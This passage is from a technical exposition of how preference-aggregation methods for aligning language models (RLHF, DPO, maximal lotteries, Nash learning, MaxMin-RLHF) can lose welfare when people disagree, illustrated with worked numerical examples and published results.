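$$\operatorname{dist}(f) = \sup \frac{\max_{\pi} \bar u(\pi)}{\bar u(\pi_f)}.$$

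The maximum is over policies that stay within the same limit on drift from the starting model as $f$, and the supremum is over populations, starting models and drift limits. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 4 means it can deliver as little as a quarter of the best achievable welfare.

Once utilities are on this scale, a separate parameter $\eta$ has to describe how decisively people choose. Person $i$ picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

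$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big).$$

Some papers call this parameter $\beta$, but here $\beta$ is the weight on the drift penalty. If people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99 per cent of cases, then $\eta = \log 99 = 4.6$.

In the opening example, $\eta = 5$ turns the differences of 4 and 2 units into 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose that the 40 per cent value $y$ at 0.8 and $y'$ at 0, and the 60 per cent value $y$ at 0 and $y'$ at 0.4. Average welfare is then 0.32 for $y$ and 0.24 for $y'$. A method that follows the majority chooses $y'$ and achieves three quarters of the best possible welfare, so the ratio of best to achieved welfare is 1.33.

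Researchers first studied distortion for voters who never make mistakes, and found that it could be very large. If 51 per cent of people prefer $y'$ by 0.001 and 49 per cent prefer $y$ by 1, a noiseless vote elects $y'$, which has about a thousandth of the average utility of $y$. Normalising each voter's utilities rules out such cases, but the distortion of every deterministic rule still grows at least as fast as the square of the number of alternatives, and Borda's is infinite. Noise can reduce distortion because it carries information about how strong people's preferences are. With $\eta = 4.6$, the nearly indifferent 51 per cent would vote almost at random, and $y$ would win by 74 per cent to 26.

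*Metric distortion* avoids the bleak results in another way. It represents people and alternatives as points in a space and treats a person's utility for an alternative as the negative of the distance between them. Many natural voting rules then have a distortion that doesn't grow with the number of alternatives. But distances must obey the triangle inequality, so if one person is close to both a legal explanation and a poem, anyone else close to the explanation must be fairly close to the poem too. Preferences over a language model's responses needn't satisfy this constraint.

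### The loss that no method can avoid

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) was the first systematic analysis of the distortion of alignment methods. It considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can give its responses any probabilities, which sets aside errors in generalising between prompts. It also assumes that everyone chooses with the same $\eta$ and, in the main model, that both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution $D$.

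If each person makes only one comparison, they prove that every method has a distortion of at least

$$K = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many alternatives. For large $\eta$ this is about $\eta/2$. The proof constructs a population whose votes are all coin flips. Take $\eta = 4.6$, and suppose that 18.7 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 81.3 per cent value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group picks the special response over any rival 99 per cent of the time, and the second group picks it 39 per cent of the time, which makes 50 per cent overall. Everyone is indifferent between the other responses, so those contests are also 50 to 50.

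The special response has an average utility of 0.187, and each of the others has 0.081. Nothing in the votes distinguishes the special response, so a method choosing among many responses will almost always pick one of the others, and the ratio is 2.30. As the majority's stake shrinks from 0.1 towards zero while the groups stay in balance, the ratio rises to $K = 2.34$.

If each person makes two or more comparisons, the bound still holds for any rule that gives a probability of at most $1/m$ to a response that loses every pairwise contest, where $m$ is the number of responses. RLHF without a drift penalty is one such rule. A method that used the links between one person's answers might do better, which is another reason to ask people more than one question. Without using those links, no method can improve on the bound, and a form of maximal lottery attains $K$ exactly.

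### RLHF without a drift penalty

Without the penalty, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most $K^2$. Their proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let $L = 1/4$ be the curve's slope at zero, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$ be its average slope between 0 and $\eta$, so that $K = L/\ell$. For any two responses,

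$$\eta\big(\ell\,\bar u(x) - L\,\bar u(y)\big) \;\le\; P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\big(L\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\big).$$

The argument then has two steps.

1. Borda scores average one half, so the Borda winner $\hat x$ scores at least that much. Averaging the right-hand inequality over opponents drawn from $D$ gives $\bar u(D) \le K\,\bar u(\hat x)$, where $\bar u(D)$ is the average utility of the compared responses.

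2. The winner also scores at least as much as the best response $x^*$. Applying the left-hand inequality to $x^*$ and the right-hand one to $\hat x$ gives $\bar u(x^*) \le K\,\bar u(\hat x) + (K-1)\,\bar u(D)$. Substituting the first result gives $\bar u(x^*) \le K^2\,\bar u(\hat x)$.

They also prove a lower bound for RLHF that approaches $\eta$ as $\eta$ grows. The true worst case for RLHF lies between the last two columns of this table, which is calculated from their formulas.

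| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | $\eta$ | Unavoidable for any method | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 | 11.97 |

RLHF can lose more welfare than is unavoidable because it compares two responses largely by how they do against common opponents. The following example, adapted from the proof, uses $\eta = 4.6$.

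| Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 14% | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 67% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

X beats Z by 57 to 43 when people compare them directly. But against Y, Z wins 50.6 per cent of the time and X wins 49.7 per cent. If nine tenths of the compared responses are Y, that small difference outweighs X's lead over Z, and Z gets the highest reward even though its average utility is about a third of X's. If the three responses were equally common, X would get the highest reward.

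### How the drift penalty can make the loss exponential

With the drift penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues set a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the starting model and prove that this is equivalent to a penalty. Their results also cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), because it leads to the same policy as RLHF. DPO is a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

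A penalty makes the sizes of the reward gaps matter as well as the order of the responses. *The Sign Estimator* points out that two reward functions that rank the responses identically lead to the same choice without a penalty, but generally to different choices with one. Gölz and colleagues' bad case depends on a more basic problem. The penalty can prevent the policy from choosing the best response, and the policy then has to choose between responses that the reward model ranks badly. We again take $\eta = 4.6$.

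| Share of people | Utility of J | Utility of K | Utility of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

M is by far the best response, and J is much better than K. Suppose that M makes up 98 per cent of the compared responses and J and K make up 1 per cent each. Both nearly always lose to M, but K wins 4.9 per cent of the time, because a few people like it very much, and J wins only 4.4 per cent. People prefer J to K by 69 to 31, but only one comparison in 5,000 is between those two. The fitted reward therefore ranks M first, K second and J last.

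Without a penalty, the mistake about J and K would be harmless because the policy would produce M. But suppose the starting model splits its answers evenly between J and K and produces M so rarely that no permitted policy can produce it often. The policy then moves towards K, whose average utility is 0.04, instead of J, whose average utility is 0.19.

The loss grows quickly as people choose more decisively, because J's advantage with the majority then barely affects the results of contests with M, so an ever smaller group of enthusiasts is enough to put K ahead. If that group is just large enough, and J and K appear rarely enough in the comparisons, the ratio of J's average utility to K's is as follows.

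| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | J's average utility divided by K's | Unavoidable for any method |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 34 | 3.5 |
| 99.99% | 188 | 4.6 |

### When annotators compare neighbours

If the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for any fixed $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of responses in which each narrowly beats the one before it but has lower average utility. With three equally large groups and $\eta = 4.6$, their construction begins like this.

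| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Share preferring it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 51% |
| Third | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.308 | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.270 | 54% |

At each step, the group that most liked the previous response loses all its utility, and the other two groups each gain a little less than half as much. The two smaller gains add more votes for the new response than the one large loss takes away. If annotators almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise at every step and RLHF picks the last response. As the chain gets longer, the average utility of that response falls towards zero. A direct comparison would reveal the problem early, since only 44 per cent of people would choose the fourth response over the first.

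This result doesn't depend on the drift penalty, because the limit in the proof is loose enough to allow every policy. It matters wherever new options are compared mainly with recent winners. Gölz and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They show that this kind of sampling could in principle make the rankings wrong, but not that it has. A developer who compares each new version of a model only with the previous one collects similar data, and could guard against the problem by including some comparisons with much older versions.

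### The case for RLHF

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the reply partly refines the earlier work. It analyses RLHF with *reward clipping*, which cuts off rewards beyond a set range, and attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare ($D$) and the starting model ($\pi_0$).

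Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $D$ and $\pi_0$ give to the same response. In what the paper calls a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order

$$\eta B,$$

up to logarithmic factors, and this is both an upper and a lower bound. When $D$ and $\pi_0$ are the same, the distortion is of order $\eta$, which is the best any method can achieve apart from a constant factor. The earlier paper had left that case open.

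The two results are compatible, because the exponential example needs an enormous mismatch. In that example, K's fitted reward is only 0.034 above J's, while M's is about 3 above both. A penalty weak enough to move the policy nine tenths of the way to K would multiply M's share by far more than K's. To keep M below 1 per cent of answers, the starting model must produce it less than about once in $10^{86}$ answers, although M makes up 98 per cent of the comparisons, which corresponds to a $B$ of about 200. In the general proof, $B$ grows exponentially with $\eta$, so a bound of order $\eta B$ allows exponential loss there too.

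A developer can therefore avoid this cause of exponential loss by asking people to compare the starting model's own responses, so such loss is not inherent to applying RLHF to people who disagree. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss under a mismatch as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". But for long texts, a large $B$ is easier to reach than one might expect from the figure of $10^{86}$. If another model wrote the compared responses, and was 1.5 times as likely as the starting model to write each word in them, the log ratio over 500 words is $500 \log 1.5$, or about 200. Treating paraphrases as a single response would give a smaller number, but developers who reuse preference data from another model's answers can't assume that the mismatch is small.

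The earlier lower bounds also hold when $D$ and $\pi_0$ match. No method can guarantee a distortion below $K$ from one comparison per person. Without clipping, RLHF can still have about twice that distortion when $\eta$ is large, because that lower bound doesn't depend on the penalty. Matching the distributions also doesn't prevent the loss in the chain of neighbours, which comes from how the responses are paired. In that example, the starting model produces all the responses equally often, and nearly all of them appear equally often in the comparisons.

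### Using the ratios in practice

Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable guarantee for a worst case. If people choose a response worth 0 over a response worth 1 only 1 per cent of the time, the best method delivers at least 43 per cent of the achievable average utility. But that 1 per cent is assumed rather than measured. It also has to be the same for everyone, and a careful annotator and a hurried one would have different values of $\eta$.

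The ratio also depends on where zero is set. If everyone in the scaled opening example valued both responses 0.2 more, the averages would be 0.52 and 0.44 and the ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.18. Nobody's preferences or votes would change, and the absolute loss would still be 0.08. Two developers with the same data could therefore report different ratios if they disagreed about how bad the worst possible response is.

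Worst-case bounds are more useful for comparing methods and showing which ways of collecting data are risky than for predicting how much welfare will be lost in practice. The populations in these proofs balance a few people with a lot at stake against many who barely care, and none of the theorems here estimate how common such populations are. When nearly everyone has similar preferences, the loss is usually much smaller. The bounds also don't measure how utility is distributed, and a policy with the highest possible average can still serve some people very badly.

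The same model gives a more direct test for a single pair of responses. With $\eta = 4.6$, suppose that 27 per cent of people gain 1 from $y$ and 73 per cent lose 0.36. Then $y$ gets only 38 per cent of the votes but has a slightly higher average utility than the alternative. A response with the higher average utility can't get a much smaller share than this, so a majority of more than about 62 per cent guarantees that the winner has the higher average utility, and a smaller majority doesn't. None of the majorities in the assisted-dying example (52, 52 and 60 per cent) is large enough. If people chose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 only 90 per cent of the time, the threshold would fall to about 53 per cent, and the 60 to 40 preference for response B over response C would be large enough. Developers who want to rely on narrow majorities therefore need evidence of how strongly people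 feel, such as graded comparisons or response times.

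## Aggregating without a single score

If majority preferences form a cycle, any set of scores must contradict at least one of them. A developer can avoid choosing which preference to contradict by giving each response a probability instead of picking a single best response.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B by 60 to 40, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 65 to 35. If they compare every pair equally often, a standard reward model ranks C first. A policy trained on it with a weak drift penalty then almost always outputs C, even though 55 per cent of the annotators prefer B to C.

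### Maximal lotteries

The *margin* of one response over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other.

| Margin of | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| B | −0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |

Imagine a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The second player then pays the first the margin of the first player's response over the second's. Anyone who always chooses the same response will lose to an opponent who notices, so it is better to choose at random with the right probabilities. A *maximal lottery* is an optimal set of probabilities for this game:

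$$p^\star \in \arg\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z),$$

where $M(y,z)$ is the margin of $y$ over $z$. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee more than zero, and a maximal lottery guarantees exactly that. If we draw one response from the lottery and another from any other distribution, a random annotator will prefer the lottery's response at least half the time.

To solve the example, suppose that the lottery uses all three responses. Its expected margin against each of them can't be negative. The average of these three margins, weighted by the lottery's own probabilities, is zero, because a lottery ties with itself. So all three must be zero:

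$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & -0.20\,p_B + 0.30\,p_C = 0\\
\text{against B:}\quad & \phantom{-}0.20\,p_A - 0.10\,p_C = 0\\
\text{against C:}\quad & -0.30\,p_A + 0.10\,p_B = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The second equation gives $p_C = 2p_A$ and the third gives $p_B = 3p_A$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A gets 1/6, B gets 1/2 and C gets 1/3. With more responses, a linear program finds the lottery quickly.

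In any three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability here because C's win over A is the largest. Under this rule, extra votes for a response can make it less common. If B's lead over C grew to 65 to 35, for example, B's probability would fall from 1/2 to 3/8, while A's would rise from 1/6 to 3/8.

### Properties and weaknesses

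If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the probabilities of the others. If B were duplicated, the two copies would split its probability of one half, and A and C would keep theirs. Removing a response that the lottery never chooses also leaves the other probabilities unchanged, whereas under Borda the number of refusals in the data could determine whether A or B wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions.

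Maximal lotteries also elect Condorcet winners while preserving a shared result when electorates merge. If the same lottery is maximal in two groups, it is maximal when they combine, because its margins in the merged group are averages of its margins in the two. The earlier proof that Condorcet-consistent rules can't guarantee this used one group with a perfect cycle and another in which B was the Condorcet winner. A rule that declares a three-way tie in the first group makes B a winner in both. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third in the first group and gives B a probability of one in the second, so the two groups have no shared result that the merged group must keep.

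An option that wins by a bare majority can still get all the probability. In the assisted-dying example, A beats each rival by 52 to 48, so it gets a probability of 1, although 27 of the 100 annotators rank it last. The result is also unstable. In the version where three annotators switch and C beats A by 51 to 49, A gets 77 per cent, C 15 per cent and B 8 per cent. If three annotators instead changed their minds about A and B, B would beat both rivals and get a probability of 1. Majorities this narrow are well within the sampling error, so a new sample of annotators could easily move all the probability from A to B.

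Randomness is itself a drawback when every user should get the same answer, as with whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, though it is reasonable for requests such as naming a boat. And when majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would have preferred some other response to whichever one a user gets.

Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy of a response can change the lottery, however close the copy is to the original. This is less of a problem than it first appears, because nearly all the probability that the original loses can go to the copy, which has the same meaning. Suppose the model writes a variant of A that people prefer to A by 50.1 to 49.9, but that loses to B by 51 to 49. A falls from 100 to 32 per cent, while the variant gets 65 per cent and B gets 3 per cent.

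### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can produce far too many responses to list in a table of margins. In 2023, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to train a model towards the lottery without such a table. They called it Nash learning from human feedback, after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

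1. **A preference model.** Developers train a neural network on the usual comparisons. It takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability $P(y \succ z)$ that a person prefers the first. It doesn't give each response a score, so its predictions can form a cycle.

2. **A game between policies.** Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The aim is the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

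$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

3. **Self-play.** The policy generates responses, the preference model compares them with responses from the policy itself or an earlier version of it, and training makes the winners more likely. The updates have to be gradual. In the example, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so a policy that always jumped to the best reply would go round forever.

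4. **A drift penalty.** As in RLHF, each player pays for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, here by $\tau$ times the KL divergence. The game then has exactly one equilibrium.

With unlimited data and no penalty, the equilibrium for a single prompt is the maximal lottery. *Jackpot!* proves that this holds even if some people are indifferent, as long as they choose at random. Developers should therefore shuffle the order of the two responses, since people without a preference may favor the first.

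With the penalty, the best reply to a fixed opponent has the same form as the RLHF policy, except that a win rate replaces the reward. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right).$$

The reward in RLHF reflects how well a response does against the fixed mix of responses that annotators happened to compare. In Nash learning, a response has to do well against the policy's own responses, which change during training. If the policy produces C too often, B's win rate rises and the policy moves towards B.

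The following table gives the trained policies for the cyclic example when the starting model produces the three responses equally often. The percentages are rounded.

| Penalty weight ($\beta$ or $\tau$) | RLHF: A, B, C | Nash learning: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11%, 11%, 79% | 25%, 33%, 42% |
| 0.01 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 16%, 47%, 37% |

One weight applies to log odds and the other to probabilities, so the rows don't compare equal amounts of drift. The important difference is that, as the penalty shrinks, RLHF settles on C, while Nash learning approaches probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

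### What the experiments tested

Munos and colleagues first tried the method on summarising text. The later experiments in *Jackpot!* test the social choice theory more directly, because the researchers knew the population's preferences exactly. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour, one with ordinary RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a relative of Nash learning. Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated comparisons.

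| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two fifths rank red, green, blue and three fifths rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people choosing between red and blue only | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | One colour, almost always (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

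In the first population, 60 per cent of people rank blue first. But in a group of five people with the same split of preferences, red gets 7 Borda points and blue gets 6, because nobody ranks red last. Adding green to the choices therefore reversed the RLHF model's answer but did not change the self-play model's. In the third population, the three colours had equal support, so RLHF's choice of green was a chance result of training.

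These results show that the theory holds in actual training, at least for one prompt and three one-word answers. They don't show that people making ordinary requests would prefer the self-play model's answers. With open-ended text, the preference model would have to predict which responses people would prefer among pairs that nobody had compared, and self-play would exploit its errors just as RLHF exploits a reward model's. Red's loss may not be an improvement either, since someone who values broad acceptability could reasonably prefer red, which everybody ranks first or second, to blue, which 40 per cent rank last.

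### The best possible welfare guarantee

The case for maximal lotteries on grounds of average utility is stronger, and the proof is short. The previous section gave a bound on vote shares from Gölz and colleagues, with $L$ and $\ell$ as slopes of the logistic curve and $\eta$ as a measure of how decisively people choose. Let $\hat\pi$ be the maximal lottery and $x^*$ the response with the highest average utility. Since nothing beats the lottery,

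$$0 \;\le\; P(\hat\pi \succ x^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\big(L\,\bar u(\hat\pi) - \ell\,\bar u(x^*)\big).$$

Rearranging gives $\bar u(x^*) \le (L/\ell)\,\bar u(\hat\pi)$. The ratio $L/\ell$ is $K$, the smallest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person.

The proof for RLHF had to use Borda scores, which added a second factor of $K$. The proof for the maximal lottery avoids this factor because it compares the lottery directly with the best response. In the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, RLHF chose Z, which had an average utility of 0.09, although X's was 0.25. The majorities in that example form a cycle, and the maximal lottery chooses Y with probability 88 per cent, X with 7 per cent and Z with 4 per cent, for an average utility of 0.19.

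The same argument works when the policy must stay close to the starting model. Both players in the game face the same limit on drift, so the best permitted policy is one of the opponents that the trained policy has to hold up against. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its guarantee for every starting model, every drift limit and every way of choosing which pairs to compare, while RLHF has no such guarantee.

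The guarantee assumes enough comparisons of every pair, which are hard to collect. In the example where RLHF moved towards the worse of two responses, J and K, people preferred J to K by 69 to 31, and Nash learning would use that preference. But only one comparison in 5,000 was between J and K, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would contain about 20 of them, and the standard error on the vote share would be around 10 percentage points. If developers instead drew both responses from the starting model, which splits its answers evenly between J and K, about half of the pairs would compare J with K.

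### How often majorities cycle

Without cycles, a maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner, which simpler rules can also do. The case for a lottery therefore depends on how often cycles leave no Condorcet winner.

The theorem that cycles become almost certain in long lists of responses covers cycles anywhere in the list. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, which falls much more slowly than the probability that there are no cycles. With $n$ responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner is of order $n^{-1/2}$ for three annotators, $n^{-2/3}$ for five and $n^{-1}$ for any even number, ignoring logarithmic factors. If all rankings are equally likely and there are very many voters, the standard formula gives the following figures.

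| Responses | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 9% |

People don't rank responses at random, so the paper extends its results to a model in which responses differ in appeal. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The results still hold if the weights stay within fixed limits as the list of responses grows.

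This is less general than it sounds. In such a model, most of the population prefers whichever of two responses has the greater weight, so the whole population's majorities never form a cycle. The cycles arise because only a few annotators vote. If one response has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 2, the population prefers the first by 60 to 40, but the majority of a three-person panel prefers the second 35 per cent of the time. More annotators would remove most of these cycles, whereas a lottery would treat them as real disagreements. If the weights have fixed limits, a very long list also contains many responses almost as good as the best, so it may not matter much which one wins.

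The paper also presents the absence of a Condorcet winner as good for minorities, because Nash learning then mixes several responses. But the mixing depends on the cycle in majority preferences, not on the size of the minority. With only two responses and a 51 to 49 split, Nash learning always chooses the response that the 51 per cent prefer.

Cycles are rare in real elections with a handful of serious candidates. One occurred in the 2021 race for a Minneapolis city council seat, but voters' preferences usually follow a shared political spectrum closely enough for one candidate to beat every other head-to-head. Preferences over a language model's responses rarely follow a single spectrum as closely, so cycles are more plausible there.

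Most preference datasets can't show whether majority preferences form cycles. Many have only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. A single label per pair isn't enough either. In the assisted-dying example, a quarter of triples labelled this way would appear to cycle, although the true majorities don't. Distinguishing a 55 to 45 majority from an even split at the usual 5 per cent level takes about 270 votes, so establishing a cycle of three such majorities would take over 800 votes on a single prompt. The loss of agreement that Dong and colleagues measured in jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues also includes the effect of majorities that are consistent in direction but not in size, as in the assisted-dying example, so it can't be used as a count of cycles.

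The evidence is better for whole models than for single responses. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 37,109 votes on 23 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), cast between April and July 2025. The maximal lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is possible only if that model lost to none of the other 22. Any cycles among lower-ranked models did not affect first place. A population without serious cycles would produce this result, but votes on models average over many prompts and could hide cycles on individual prompts.

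### Ranking AI models from user votes

Khalaf and colleagues object that the Bradley–Terry scores on such leaderboards force varied preferences into one order and may not rank first a model that beats all the others. A company can also change the ranking by entering several variants of one model. A maximal lottery avoids both problems, but it gives a set of winners with probabilities instead of a full ranking, so it doesn't help someone choose between the eighth and ninth best models.

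Khalaf and colleagues' main finding is that ordinary maximal lotteries have a weakness of their own, because small changes in who votes can have large effects. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, all by 80 to 20. Spanish-speaking users differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20. If 51 per cent of voters speak English, the lottery always selects model 1. If 49 per cent do, it selects models 1 and 3 with a probability of 49.5 per cent each and model 2 with a probability of 1 per cent.

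Their remedy is a *robust lottery*, which maximises the worst expected margin over a range of possible mixes of voters. If the mix could be anything from all English speakers to all Spanish speakers, the robust lottery picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. Model 2 is included because it beats model 3, the only model that beats model 1 among Spanish speakers. This lottery wins at least 40 per cent of contests in either group against any opponent. Model 1 alone would win only 20 per cent against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

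Khalaf and colleagues grouped the LMArena votes by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. When they allowed any mix of the four languages, the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, the groups with the lowest win rates did better and the best-served groups did slightly worse. The gap between training and test results fell from about 6 percentage points to about 2. The same linear program can include a limit on average cost, so a company could choose a mix of models within a budget.

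The evidence that language groups want different models is weaker. The five pairs of models with the sharpest disagreements come from 253 possible pairs, and they rest on few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Claude Opus 4 on Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17 votes) and Russian (10 votes) prompts and lost on English ones (54 votes). Some of the apparent disagreement is probably due to chance.

The analyst also has to decide how much the mix of voters could change. Khalaf and colleagues' formula for sampling error would allow about 2.4 per cent of the weight to move between the four groups. Protecting the worst-served language completely means allowing all of it to move, and whether to do that is a judgement about fairness that can't be settled from the votes. The experiments compare robust lotteries with ordinary ones, so they don't show how often a Bradley–Terry leaderboard would put a different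 model first. When one model beats all the others by clear margins, as a leader often does, the two methods will usually put the same model first.

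## Keeping minority preferences in the result

When there are only two responses, a maximal lottery gives all its probability to the one that the majority prefers, however small that majority is. This is a problem because the same people often lose every time. It would matter little if different people lost each time. For example, if everyone had an independent 60 per cent chance of being in the majority on each prompt, only about one person in 10,000 would lose on ten prompts in a row.

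Suppose people ask a model for feedback on their work in ten prompts. On every prompt, the same 60 out of 100 people want a blunt answer and the other 40 want a gentle one. Each person values their favourite answer at 1 and the opposite at 0. Everyone ranks a compromise, frank but kind, second.

| Policy | Total for each of the 60 | Total for each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt every time | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
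| Blunt 60% of the time, gentle 40% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Compromise, if worth 0.5 to everyone | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Compromise, if worth 0.8 to everyone | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The compromise has the highest average if it is worth more than 0.6, but voting doesn't select it. The blunt answer beats each of the other two answers by 60 to 40 and also wins under Borda, with 120 points to 100 for the compromise and 80 for the gentle answer. Proportional mixing gives the minority something but has a lower average.

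### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an early remedy. They prove that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of the best policy for a group, by an amount that grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They therefore give each group $g$ its own reward $r_g$ and maximise the lowest score:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

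If group membership is unknown, the method estimates it with a version of expectation–maximisation that assigns each annotator to a single group instead of giving a probability for each group. At each reinforcement learning step, the method then finds the group with the lowest score and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

In a first test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the two goals are compatible and neither group cared much about the other's.

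A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's in one of three datasets.

| Training | First group | Second group |
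|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups at 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The MaxMin model learned from equal groups, so the second row is the fair baseline. Relative to it, the second group gained 8 points on this dataset but only 2 and 3 points on the other two. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points.

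MaxMin is weakest when a group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with different proportions and found that the minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before it did nearly as well as the majority. MaxMin trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons, so the smallest group gets the least accurate model. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a small set of traits from everybody's data and estimates only how much weight each group gives each trait. With 10,000 comparisons and a 5 per cent minority, a separate model might have to fit 4,096 weights to 500 comparisons, whereas with eight shared traits the group needs only eight weights. Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20 per cent higher than MaxMin's. SharedRep-RLHF should help least when a minority cares about something nobody else does, because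 the only evidence of that trait is then the minority's own few comparisons.

Training to raise the lowest group score doesn't always raise it the most. In experiments on the GlobalQA dataset, *APPA* (2026) found that this training made groups' scores fairly even, but that its own adaptive method gave the worst-off group a higher score.

A more basic difficulty is that developers can't tell from comparisons which group is worst off, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the fit. In the feedback example, maximising the lower score gives blunt answers half the time (or the compromise, if it is worth more than 0.5). But if the fitted rewards for the 40 were all 1 higher, the 60 would always look worse off, and the policy would give blunt answers every time. A developer first has to choose a common zero, for example by setting every group's score for the starting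 model to the same value, and that choice is a judgement about fairness.

### Between the average and the worst-off

Economists have a family of welfare functions that runs from the average to the minimum. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and gets utility $v_g > 0$ from a policy, its welfare is

$$W_\alpha=\Big(\sum_g w_g\,v_g^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

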